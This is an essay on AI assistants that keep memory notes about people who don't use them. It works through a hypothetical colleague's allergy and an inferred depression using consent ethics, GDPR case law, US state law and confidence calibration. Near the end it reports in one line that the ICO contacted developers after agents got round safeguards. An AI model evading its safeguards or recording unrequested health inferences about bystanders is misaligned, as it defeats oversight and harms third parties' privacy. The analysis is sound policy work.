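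### Two precedents

Medical researchers faced the same question in the late 1990s. A father read a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent his adult daughter for a study of twins. It included questions about her relatives' health, including whether her father had suffered from depression. He complained to federal officials that the researchers were seeking medical information about him without his consent. The officials concluded that the university's ethics board should have considered whether the relatives were also research subjects. They suspended human research at the university in early 2000, although they had also found wider faults in its oversight.

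The daughter's willingness to answer did not settle the question of her father's consent. But the case didn't establish that researchers must always ask every relative, a requirement that many researchers feared would cripple the study of inherited disease. American rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research would otherwise be impracticable. Doctors also record that a patient's father had depression without asking the father's permission. They do so for a purpose that most people accept, and under a duty of confidentiality that Ana's assistant doesn't have.

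A newer dispute concerns AI notetakers, programs that join online meetings and transcribe them. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no account with the notetaking company Otter.ai, sued it in a federal court in California. Brewer alleged that Otter's software had recorded a meeting he attended, that the company used such recordings to train its systems, and that it left it to customers to get everyone else's permission. Other non-users brought similar suits. Brewer's case depends on whether a customer can consent for the other people in a meeting. Federal wiretapping law generally allows a recording if one party agrees, while California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree.

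Consent is also much easier to get for Otter.ai than for Ana's provider, because everyone whose voice the software records is in the meeting, whereas Ben isn't there when Ana types. The host can ask participants before the meeting starts, and anyone who objects can speak up or leave.

### Substitutes for consent

If providers can't get valid consent from most third parties, they can still give them some of what consent protects. (Data protection law also recognises grounds other than consent.) The four usual proposals treat Ben's allergy, which Ana stated, and his supposed depression, which the assistant inferred, quite differently:

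| Substitute | "Can't eat nuts" | "May be depressed" | What the provider must know about Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Kept | Kept | How to reach him, unless the notice is public |
| Objection register | Kept unless he has objected | Kept unless he has objected | Enough to match him to his objection |
| Presumed consent for ordinary facts | Kept | Not kept | Nothing more |
| Ban on sensitive inferences | Kept | Not kept | Nothing more |

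Presumed consent and the ban look more promising to me for someone in Ben's position. They work even if he never hears of the assistant, and they don't require the provider to learn who he is.

Notice is the least demanding option. Wellyanto and colleagues call it "the floor" and leave open whether access should then depend on people opting in or opting out. Ben could learn from a public notice that Muse keeps pages on its users' contacts, but not whether he is in one. Smart home devices also record people who never bought them. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found that several apps let users enter relatives' health information with no guidance on getting those relatives' consent. The apps' policies typically treat only the account holder or device owner as a user, which leaves everyone else without a way to refuse or negotiate. A policy that does mention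 other people may cover only some of them. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), a review of 20 brands' policies, describes a company that promises to delete data about children submitted without a parent's consent but does not mention adult visitors.

An objection register would work like the lists that people join to stop telephone marketing. Ben would enter his email address once, and assistants would keep no notes on its owner. The provider could store a scrambled version of the address, which would let it recognise the address in Ana's inbox without keeping a readable copy. The register would not cover the line "Ben, colleague", which contains no address to match. It would also need a check that the person registering is Ben. It would favour people who follow technology news. A blanket objection could also remove the allergy warning along with the guess about his mood.

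Presumed consent rests on the idea that Ben would agree if asked. Most people with a nut allergy would want a host's assistant to remember it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning because a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. I think he was right, and that "presumed consent" is a judgment that an entry is harmless and good for the person it describes. The American conditions for waiving consent in research are a better test because they require an explicit judgment about risk and welfare. Recording the allergy passes this test if the assistant uses it only for meals, while recording the guess about depression fails because of the risk alone.

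It is harder to say whether Ben's consent can be presumed for a record of his lateness. Ana saw it and it seems ordinary, but *What should AI forget?* (2026) includes performance issues and workplace conflict in its taxonomy of sensitive information, alongside private information about close friends and relatives. A provider that followed the taxonomy strictly would keep very little about anyone's colleagues, but one that presumed consent to recording whatever people can see in an office would keep a log of Ben's arrivals, which no colleague would write down without a reason.

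A ban on sensitive inferences doesn't restrict what Ana tells the assistant, but it stops the assistant from adding its own conclusions about matters such as health, religion or sexuality. Dickey describes a version in Colorado's privacy law, which requires companies to delete certain sensitive inferences within hours unless the person explicitly consents. A provider could go further and never store them. During a conversation, the assistant could still consider that Ben might be unwell and suggest that Ana be kind to him.

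Such a ban is hard to enforce. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. But the researchers found specially protected data in the memories of 54% of the people they studied, and health information in those of 35%. GPT-4o's labels were imperfect, but users had seldom asked ChatGPT to remember anything. A filter that catches "may be depressed" could also easily let through "has seemed flat since the spring", which Ana would take to mean the same thing.

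## What does privacy law require?

Consent is only one of six legal grounds on which a company in Europe may use information about someone, so a provider that never asks Ben may still be acting lawfully. The main statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. After Brexit, the United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, with the same numbering and mostly the same wording. British courts still generally follow the EU Court of Justice's pre-2021 decisions and may consider its later ones.

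### A guess as personal data

The GDPR covers *personal data*, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (the *data subject*). Ben's job title clearly qualifies, but the guess that he may be depressed is a less obvious case because it was inferred rather than observed and could be false.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the examining body for the data it held on him. It withheld his exam script, arguing that the script contained no personal data. The Court held that personal data includes information that is "not only objective but also subjective, in the form of opinions and assessments", as long as its content, purpose or effect links it to a particular person. The examiner's comments met this condition because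 they gave an opinion of Nowak's performance. "May be depressed" also meets it, because its content is about Ben and it would affect him if the assistant used it when Ana was choosing a project leader.

A provider might prefer an older judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014). Three applicants for Dutch residence permits each wanted to see the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer explained the proposed decision. The Court accepted that an applicant's name, date of birth and religion were personal data, but held that the officer's legal analysis was not in itself personal data. Mondaq's *Court of Justice rules on the definition of personal data* explains that people have a right of access so that they can check data about themselves and have errors corrected, and that seeing the legal analysis would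 not serve that aim.

By this reasoning, the guess about Ben is in the same category as the examiner's comments. Ben can check a claim about his own mood against the facts, whereas an asylum seeker who reads a legal analysis can only dispute an interpretation of the law. *YS* might still limit what Ben can see of the assistant's other output. Suppose the assistant writes that a project leader needs stamina and that Ben is therefore unsuitable. The sentence about what leaders need isn't about Ben, so a provider could refuse to show it to him.

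*EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that had collapsed. An EU agency had asked for the comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that a personal opinion is always linked to the person who expresses it, with no need to examine its content, purpose or effect. Ana's remark that Ben looks tired is therefore personal data about Ana as well as about Ben. The guess about depression has no human author, so it doesn't become Ana's data in the same way.

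The Court also held that coded data can be personal data for one holder but not another, depending on whether the holder can work out who the person is. The provider may be able to identify Ben from a note that says only "Ben, colleague", because it also has Ana's account and perhaps her inbox, where Ben's email signature gives his full name and address. It would have a better argument that it can't identify him if it encrypted the note with a key only Ana held. No court has decided how far this would help a company whose own software wrote the note before encrypting it. *SRB* suggests the company could have difficulty, because for the duty to inform people, the Court judges identifiability at the time the data are collected and from the point of view of the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process them.

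### When a guess is health data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of certain sensitive data, including data about physical or mental health, religion and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

The Court has interpreted this category broadly since *Lindqvist* (2003). Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist in a Swedish parish, made web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds, which the Court treated as health data. Ana might easily type something similar about Ben.

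*OT* (case C-184/20, 2022) extended the category of sensitive data to facts that somebody could deduce. Under a Lithuanian anti-corruption law, the head of a publicly funded body had to declare private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and the authorities would publish part of the declaration online. A partner's name isn't sensitive on its own, but next to the declarant's name it can reveal that the two are a same-sex couple. The Court held that publishing data that could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data.

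A note seems to stay in the category even if it is uncertain or wrong. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether it concerns a platform's user or someone else. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), which concerned a pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, the Court held that customers' orders were health data even if it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. So a note that Ben "may be depressed" is very likely health data in the EU, even if he is tired only because he has a new baby.

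Taken literally, these judgments make almost everything sensitive. Lateness and a tired face could suggest illness, so on the broadest reading Ana's original message would fall under the same ban as the guess. The Court hasn't yet said how remote a deduction must be before it no longer counts. Ben's note is an easier case than most because the assistant drew the conclusion from the clues and wrote it down.

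The answer is less clear in Britain. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, says an educated guess doesn't count as sensitive data unless the organisation means to draw the inference or to treat someone differently because of it. A provider could say that it never set out to diagnose anybody. But *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report on AI agents, advises organisations to assess whether an agent might infer and use sensitive data even when its purpose doesn't require any. If it might, the ICO advises them either to have an Article 9 exception ready and tell people this could happen, or to restrict the agent's ability to draw such inferences.

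Ben's nut allergy is also health data, far more clearly than the guess about depression is. The GDPR therefore puts the allergy, the most useful entry in Ana's assistant, in the same category as the guess, the most objectionable one.

### The household exemption and the controller

The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do in the course of "a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone with an address book would have to comply with data protection law.

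The Court has kept the exemption narrow. Lindqvist couldn't rely on it because her pages were open to an indefinite number of people on the internet. František Ryneš, a Czech man, couldn't rely on it either. He had put a camera on his house after attackers repeatedly broke his windows, and it filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite. In *Ryneš* (2014) the Court held that filming a public space was not purely a household activity, but added that protecting one's home and family could still be a lawful reason to film.

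Ana doesn't publish her assistant's notes or point a camera at the street, so the exemption would normally cover what she writes about her sister or a friend. Ben is a harder case because he is a colleague and she was rearranging a work meeting. The GDPR's preamble describes household activities as having no connection with professional or commercial activity. If Ana's employer supplied the assistant, the employer probably has duties of its own towards Ben.

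Even when the exemption protects Ana, it doesn't protect the provider. According to its preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for people's household activities. The provider's duties to Ben depend on whether it is a controller or a *processor*. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes controllers as the main decision-makers. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. Almost all the duties that matter to Ben, such as telling him about the note and answering his requests, fall on controllers. If the provider were only a processor working for Ana, and the exemption covered her, Ben would have nobody to complain to.

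Providers have some basis for claiming to be processors. Ana decides which accounts to connect and what to ask, much as she decides what to keep in an online mailbox. The comparison is reasonable for her saved messages but much weaker for the notes, because Meta chose to have Muse keep a page for each person, wrote the headings and set the hourly updates. A processor that makes such decisions for itself becomes a controller under Article 28.

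Older cases about the internet also favour treating the provider as a controller. The Court held in *Google Spain* (2014) that a search engine is a controller for the personal data on pages it indexes, even though other people wrote them. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone had posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number, on a Romanian website. The Court held that the site's operator was also a controller and had to check advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. However, both companies made information available to the public, which Ana's assistant doesn't do.

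An agent's autonomy doesn't change who is responsible. The ICO rejects the idea of treating agents as legal entities that an organisation could blame for errors, but it has not settled how to divide responsibility among the companies involved. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO sought evidence this autumn on who counts as the controller, among other matters.

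### The lawful ground

A controller needs one of the six grounds in Article 6. Ben hasn't consented, and Ana's contract with the provider can't help, because a contract counts only if the data subject is a party to it. The provider has no legal duty to keep notes on him and performs no public task, and his life isn't in danger. That leaves *legitimate interests*, which the provider can rely on if it satisfies three conditions:

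1. The provider or someone else, such as Ana, has a legitimate interest. In 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court accepted that a commercial interest can qualify.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, so the provider has no equally effective and less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. Ben's interests and rights don't override it. What he could reasonably expect matters a great deal here.

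Ben's job title and work email address should pass. They help Ana arrange meetings, and nobody would be surprised that a colleague's assistant has them. His lateness might justify moving one meeting, but an assistant can do that without recording that he was late, so a permanent log would probably fail at the second step. The guess about his mood does badly at the third step as well as the second. He wouldn't expect a company he has never dealt with to speculate about his health, and the guess could lose him work. Entries that pass must also satisfy the separate principle of data minimisation.

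To process health data, the provider needs an Article 9 exception as well as a legitimate interest. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, but it must come from Ben. Another allows processing to protect someone's life, but only when that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A third covers data that people have "manifestly made public", which the Court held in the 2023 Meta case requires a clear choice to make the data public. Ben doesn't make that choice by arriving at the office tired. The remaining exceptions deal with matters such as medical care, employment law and research, and none fits an assistant's private notes.

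So the guess about depression probably has no lawful basis in the EU, and on a strict reading neither does the provider's note of the nut allergy. Ana can write the allergy in a notebook because the household exemption covers her, but her assistant might not be allowed to remember it for her unless Ben explicitly agrees, which he might gladly do. This is awkward, because few people with a dangerous allergy would want the law to stop an assistant from remembering it.

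The Court has eased the same problem for search engines. In *GC and Others* (2019), it held that the Article 9 ban applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means the ban applies when someone asks it to remove a link. Otherwise Google would have to check the whole web for sensitive data in advance. An assistant's provider could ask for similar treatment of the messages and emails its users bring in. Its case would be weaker for the notes, because its own software writes them and could leave the sensitive ones out. The Court also sometimes requires checks in advance, as it did in *Russmedia*.

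### The duty to tell Ben

Article 14 applies when a controller gets personal data from someone other than the data subject. The provider would have to tell Ben who it is, what kinds of data it has, why it has them, where it got them, which legal ground it relies on and what rights he has. The Court indicated in *Másdi* (2024) that the Article also covers data a controller generates itself, so it isn't limited to what Ana typed. The ICO calls using people's data without their knowledge "invisible processing" and points out that it can prevent them from exercising their rights.

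The provider has at most a month to inform Ben. If it uses the data to contact him, it must inform him in the first message, and if it passes the data to another recipient, it must inform him by the time it does so. The rule about contact could make notice easier. When Ana's assistant emails Ben an invitation, a line at the bottom could state that the assistant keeps information about him and link to the details. The provider would need no new data to do this.

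A controller does not have to inform people if doing so is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. According to the GDPR's preamble, the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards are relevant. A controller that uses this exception must still protect people's interests in other ways, including by publishing the information.

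Regulators and courts have differed over how much effort to notify people is too much. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined the data company Bisnode about €220,000. Bisnode had gathered details of more than six million people in business from public registers, emailed about 90,000 of them, and relied on a website notice for most of the rest because of the cost of post. Over 12,000 of those emailed objected to the processing, which suggests that a notice people don't see is a poor substitute for contacting them directly. A Polish court later narrowed the decision. In Britain, a tribunal found in 2023 that the credit reference company Experian should have notified about 5.3 million people, but didn't order it to do so because of the expense.

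If Ben's address is in Ana's inbox, the provider can hardly argue that notifying him would be too expensive. Its better argument is that notifying him would disclose Ana's private use of an assistant, though it isn't clear that this counts as impairing the purpose of the processing. If the provider has only "Ben, colleague", Article 11 helps it, because a controller that doesn't need to identify someone needn't collect more data just to comply with the GDPR. Ben could then expect a public notice for non-users at most. This avoids further data collection about him but leaves him uninformed.

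### Ben's rights and Ana's

If Ben does find out, he has several rights against the controller. The ones most relevant to the note are these:

| Right | What Ben could ask for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Confirmation that the provider has data about him, a copy, and the source | The copy must not harm other people's rights |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data, or a statement added to incomplete data | A guess may not count as inaccurate |
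| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of data that are unlawful or no longer needed | Exceptions such as legal claims and free expression |
| Restriction (Article 18) | A freeze on most uses while the provider checks a claim he disputes | The provider has to learn of the dispute |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing based on legitimate interests | The provider may show compelling grounds to continue |

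The Court explained in *Nowak* that an exam candidate can't use rectification to change wrong answers afterwards, but could use it if the examiners had mistakenly put someone else's answers under the candidate's name. If the assistant had confused two colleagues called Ben, correction would be straightforward. If it had the right Ben and guessed badly, the provider might reply that "may be depressed" only records a possibility. UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and whether adding a confidence level would make such a guess accurate is a separate question. Erasure is more promising for Ben because he wouldn't have to prove the guess wrong. If the provider had no Article 9 exception, it processed the data unlawfully and must delete them, though whether deletion removes every trace is a technical matter.

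The right to object suits someone who doesn't want to discuss his health. Ben only has to explain how the processing affects his particular situation, without saying whether he is depressed, and the provider then has to justify continuing.

All these rights require the provider to find the relevant records. It may ask Ben for more information if it reasonably doubts his identity, and under Article 11 it can refuse most requests if it shows that it can't identify him. He can overcome this by supplying details such as his email address and Ana's name. But people who don't know which acquaintance uses an assistant can't supply that name, so the provider would have to search every user's private files. A company that has promised not to look inside those files would have to break its promise or build a search that shows staff only the matches.

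Ana's rights make access even harder. Ben is entitled to a copy of his data, but the copy must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". Article 15 also entitles him to any available information about the source, which is Ana. Since *SRB*, her opinion that he looked tired is clearly her personal data too. The Law Society of Ireland's *CJEU ruling knock-on for subject-access requests* predicts that the judgment will matter for work emails and other internal messages that contain personal views, where an organisation has to balance the interests of more than one data subject.

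Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, the controller needn't disclose information that identifies another person unless that person agrees or disclosure would be reasonable without their agreement. In deciding what is reasonable, the controller has to consider any duty of confidentiality and whether the person has refused. Ana could well refuse, because she thought she was talking to her assistant in private.

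Under the GDPR's preamble, controllers should not use other people's rights as a reason to withhold everything. A provider could give Ben the inference, leave out Ana's words and describe the source as "another user". In a team of five this would hardly protect her, since Ben can probably guess who mentioned his lateness. If a user has asked for advice about a violent partner, even confirming to him that a record exists could put her in danger. Giving every third party full access would therefore be unsafe, but without any access people like Ben couldn't discover a damaging guess. How much to disclose has to depend on who is asking and about whom, which a provider with millions of users can't easily judge.

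### California and Colorado

Privacy laws in two American states deal with inferences more explicitly than the GDPR does, but both leave large gaps for people in Ben's position.

Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, advised that residents can ask to see these inferences even when the business generated them internally or drew them from public records. The business must then disclose the inferences, but it may keep its algorithm secret. The Act defines a "consumer" as any California resident, so Ben needn't be a customer of the provider.

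His position is weaker when he tries to use these rights. The right to deletion covers only information that the business collected *from* the person who asks, and Ben gave the provider nothing. The Act also exempts information that a business maintains on behalf of another individual from requests for access, correction and deletion. A provider would surely argue that this exemption covers Ana's memory file. The exemption makes sense for photographs and letters in online storage, because a person who appears in someone else's holiday pictures shouldn't be able to delete them. It arguably doesn't extend to conclusions that the provider's software added unasked, for the same reasons that make the provider look like a controller in Europe.

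California also doesn't require a business to link information to a person if the business doesn't normally keep it in a form that identifies anyone. Ben may therefore be unable to exercise his rights over a short note such as "Ben, colleague", but could do so more easily with a full page that includes his surname and birthday.

The rules under Colorado's Privacy Act are closer to a ban on guesses about health. They define a *sensitive data inference* as one that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate, for example, someone's mental or physical health condition, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. A company generally needs the person's consent for such an inference. For people over 13, it can go without consent only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours, doesn't pass it on, and uses it for nothing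 else. An assistant that guessed at Ben's health while drafting a kind message and then deleted the guess might qualify for this exception, but it would not if it saved the guess for six months.

Colorado's definition of a consumer weakens this protection for Ben because it excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. Ana saw him at work and was rearranging a work meeting, so the provider could argue that the rule doesn't cover him. It would more clearly cover her sister or a friend. The Act also excuses companies from answering requests when they can't reasonably connect the data with the person who asks. Asking for consent raises the same problem of identifying the person, which gives a provider a reason not to keep such inferences about anyone.

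### The position in December 2026

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, and the regulator confirmed the launch the same day. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said the office had spoken to Meta beforehand about its legal responsibilities, including that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public appears to include people like Ben, for whom Muse has no settings. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so that the ICO can examine the product as it develops. The statement doesn't announce a formal investigation or declare Muse lawful.

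Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* that Britain's competition and financial services regulators also issued warnings within hours. Their warnings concerned consumer law and agents that handle money.

The ICO has so far relied mainly on persuasion. In October, ten AI developers, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. These cover clearer explanations of training and better ways for people to exercise their rights (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The ICO acknowledged that removing someone's details from a trained model is still an unsolved problem. It also contacted several developers after reports that agents had got round safeguards. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, warned that "autonomy is not an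 excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

Detailed British rules for agents are still to come. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the January report was expressly neither guidance nor a formal statement of the regulator's expectations. In May the ICO (2026) announced plans for dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI. The code will have statutory force and will draw on evidence the ICO gathered until 20 November. Alongside the Muse statement, the ICO published initial expectations for consumer agents. The January report acknowledges that a personal assistant may need information about "third parties the user interacts with", but it doesn't explain how a provider should inform those people or answer their requests.

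The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have made it explicit that information isn't personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. This could have helped a provider that holds a note on "Ben, colleague". The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that this amendment would significantly narrow the definition of personal data and go further than the Court had, as LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes* reports.

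National governments then dropped the new test. A compromise text in May deleted it and two of the Commission's three other main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the governments agreed their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for replacing names with codes. The position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb calls the result "massive loopholes for AI".

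Easier training wouldn't by itself make the note about Ben lawful, because keeping a page on a named colleague is a different activity. The Commission's original proposal went further and would have confirmed that operating an AI system, as well as developing one, can be a legitimate interest. It also included a new exception for sensitive data that remain in a system despite the company's efforts to keep them out. The company would have to remove such data when it found them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop the system from using or disclosing them. This exception might cover a stray mention of Ben's health in a training set, but it is hard to see how it could cover a memory designed to record what is going on in people's lives.

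The proposals aren't law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Parliament, the Council and the Commission still have to agree on a final text. Until they do, the existing GDPR applies. No court has ruled on an assistant's notes about someone who doesn't use the assistant.

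## How far does stating uncertainty limit the harm?

A more careful assistant would add *stated uncertainty* to its note about Ben, meaning a confidence level and the evidence for each claim. The note might then read "Ben may be depressed (21%; inferred from one remark by Ana)". This is more honest than the original note and less likely to mislead Ana. But it protects Ben only if the number is roughly right and stays attached to the claim, and some of his objections would have nothing to do with certainty.

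### A design that stores its doubts

The general user models of Shaikh and colleagues already work this way. They describe the user, but the same format could hold claims about Ben. They start from *observations*, such as an email or a screenshot, each with its source and time. From these, a language model writes *propositions*, single sentences that may or may not be true. When a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the proposition that the user is invited gets a confidence of 1.0, while the one that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4, because nobody has said that they do.

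The language model writes out its reasoning, states the proposition, and then rates its support from 1 to 10, with instructions to be conservative. The researchers ask for this rating because probabilities read directly from the model's internals are often overconfident. Each proposition also links to the observations behind it, so Ana could see that a claim about Ben is based on a single message.

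When new material arrives, the system searches for related propositions. It multiplies each one's relevance by exp(−2αt), where t is the proposition's age in days and α is a decay score the language model gave it. Old propositions therefore come up less often, but this decay doesn't change their confidence. A revision step then rewrites old propositions in light of new ones and can raise or lower their confidence. Propositions whose confidence falls to zero stay in the store for the user to see, though searches normally leave them out.

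The paper's example shows how easily revision can remove uncertainty. The system holds the proposition that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It adds another, also at 6, that the user messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It then merges the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at 10, which is broader and less flattering than either original claim. In the same way, a system could merge Ben's lateness and his missed deadline into "Ben is struggling", at 10.

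A privacy filter checks each observation first. It uses what the system has learned about the user's sharing habits to assess what type of data is involved, whom the data concern, who would receive them and whether the system should have them. For a professor who has never shared login details with anyone, it blocks a bank password. These criteria come from contextual integrity, but the filter learns its norms from the user. If Ana often discusses Ben's moods with colleagues, the filter could allow the system to record them. One person who tried the system made a similar complaint, that the filter had treated sensitive topics they had discussed with others as acceptable to save.

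### How good the confidence scores were

Confidence scores are informative only if they have good *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the claims are true. Of all the claims that a well-calibrated system makes at 70%, about 70% are true. Shaikh and colleagues used the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

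Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. At a confidence of 0.8, a true claim adds 0.04 to the sum and a false one adds 0.64. The score measures more than calibration, because it also improves when a system gives true claims more confidence than false ones.

In the main test, 18 people each gave the system their last 200 emails. They then judged whether ten of its propositions, and ten from each of two stripped-down versions, were accurate. The five people who tried the Gumbo assistant also judged propositions, which the system had based on what was on their screens. The last column of the table gives the score the system would get if it gave every claim the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy.

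| Test | Accuracy | Brier score | Same confidence for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, full system | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Emails, without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Screens, full system | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Retrieval hardly changed how many propositions were true, but it halved the Brier score. Looking up earlier evidence mainly improved the confidence levels.

The paper describes the full system as well calibrated in both studies, which seems generous. With emails, it scored about the same as the simple alternative. With screens, it scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. However, the errors came mostly from underconfidence, and every email proposition with a confidence of 10 was correct. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this kind of error because an overconfident assistant would presume too much about its user. Underconfidence would also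 be the safer error in a note about Ben.

But it might not carry over to him. Many of the propositions were easy, such as that someone was annoyed by notifications from a website. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that language models are underconfident on easy tests and most overconfident on difficult ones. The mood of a man who has never spoken to the assistant is difficult to infer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are also more overconfident about their own answers than about answers a user supplies. Ana supplied "looks tired", and the assistant came up with the guess about depression itself.

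Confidence was even less informative in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which six language models guessed writers' ages. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The study used only three items, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Confidence was somewhat more useful in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), where agents were consistently too confident but their scores still helped to rank likely successes above likely failures. The paper also cites a survey which found that stated confidence becomes more inflated as an agent's memory grows. After a year of notes on Ben, an assistant might state more confidence in its guesses about him without being right more often.

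*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that measuring calibration requires a confidence score and a judgment of whether the output is correct. The participants in Shaikh's studies could make that judgment because the propositions were about them. Ben does not judge the assistant's claims about him. Ana could, but the scores would then measure how well the assistant matches her opinion of him.

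The researchers asked participants to skip grading any proposition that violated their privacy, and participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180. One participant, who flagged two, was surprised to see friends named, and nobody asked those friends what they thought. Another, who flagged three, described a false proposition that the system had based on a phishing email and given fairly high confidence. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the propositions that participants most objected to.

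### Ben's case in numbers

An invented example shows how to calculate a good confidence level for Ben. Suppose 8% of people in his position are depressed (the *base rate*), and 60% of depressed colleagues arrive late in a given month, compared with 20% of the others. Lateness is then three times as likely if someone is depressed. Among 1,000 colleagues, 80 are depressed, and 48 of them arrive late. Of the other 920, 184 arrive late. So 48 of the 232 late colleagues, or about 21%, are depressed.

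The same calculation is shorter in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

(0.08 / 0.92) × 3 ≈ 0.26, which is a probability of 0.26 / 1.26 ≈ 21%

Most people who think of depression when a colleague is late probably forget the 8%. An assistant that takes it into account will conclude that Ben is probably not depressed.

Ana also said that Ben looks tired. If tiredness is also three times as likely in depressed people, the assistant might multiply by three again, which gives odds of 0.78 and a probability of about 44%. That is correct only if the two clues are independent, so that, for example, among people who aren't depressed, those who arrive late are no more tired than those who arrive on time. This is very unlikely, because people who sleep badly tend to be both tired and late, whether the cause is depression or a new baby. Once the assistant knows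 that Ben is late, his tiredness adds little evidence of depression, and the right figure could be much closer to 21% than to 44%.

Memory systems can easily treat related clues as independent evidence and count them twice. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores several rival conclusions, each with a probability, to prevent "self-reinforcing error". For example, an agent that stores "API X failed" after a few timeouts will avoid that online service and never discover that it was only busy. The system stores both explanations. When the researchers planted false conclusions in its memory, it corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stores one conclusion at a time. For Ben, it could store "has a new baby" alongside "is depressed", which would improve on the original note.

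Its numbers would serve him less well. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion that has probability p, the system updates p to:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

The rule treats each clue as independent. The system also raises the score of any new conclusion to at least 0.7, however low the language model rated it. A guess at 21% would therefore enter the memory at 70%, and a second clue of the same strength would raise it to 1 − 0.30 × 0.79, or about 76%. Evidence for a contradictory conclusion cuts the figure to 25%, but the system would get that evidence only if Ana mentioned the baby. Liao and colleagues say these scores are for ranking and updating and are not calibrated probabilities, but someone who saw "76%" on Ben's page would have no reason to suspect that.

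The instructions in *H-Mem* (2026) are stricter, allowing a long-term memory only if at least two distinct source events support it. This rule would exclude the guess from Ana's first message, but two remarks about the same bad week might be enough to let it in.

A probability can also tell the assistant when to leave Ben alone. Let B be the benefit of acting if he is depressed, and C the cost of acting if he isn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when:

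pB > (1 − p)C, or B / C > (1 − p) / p

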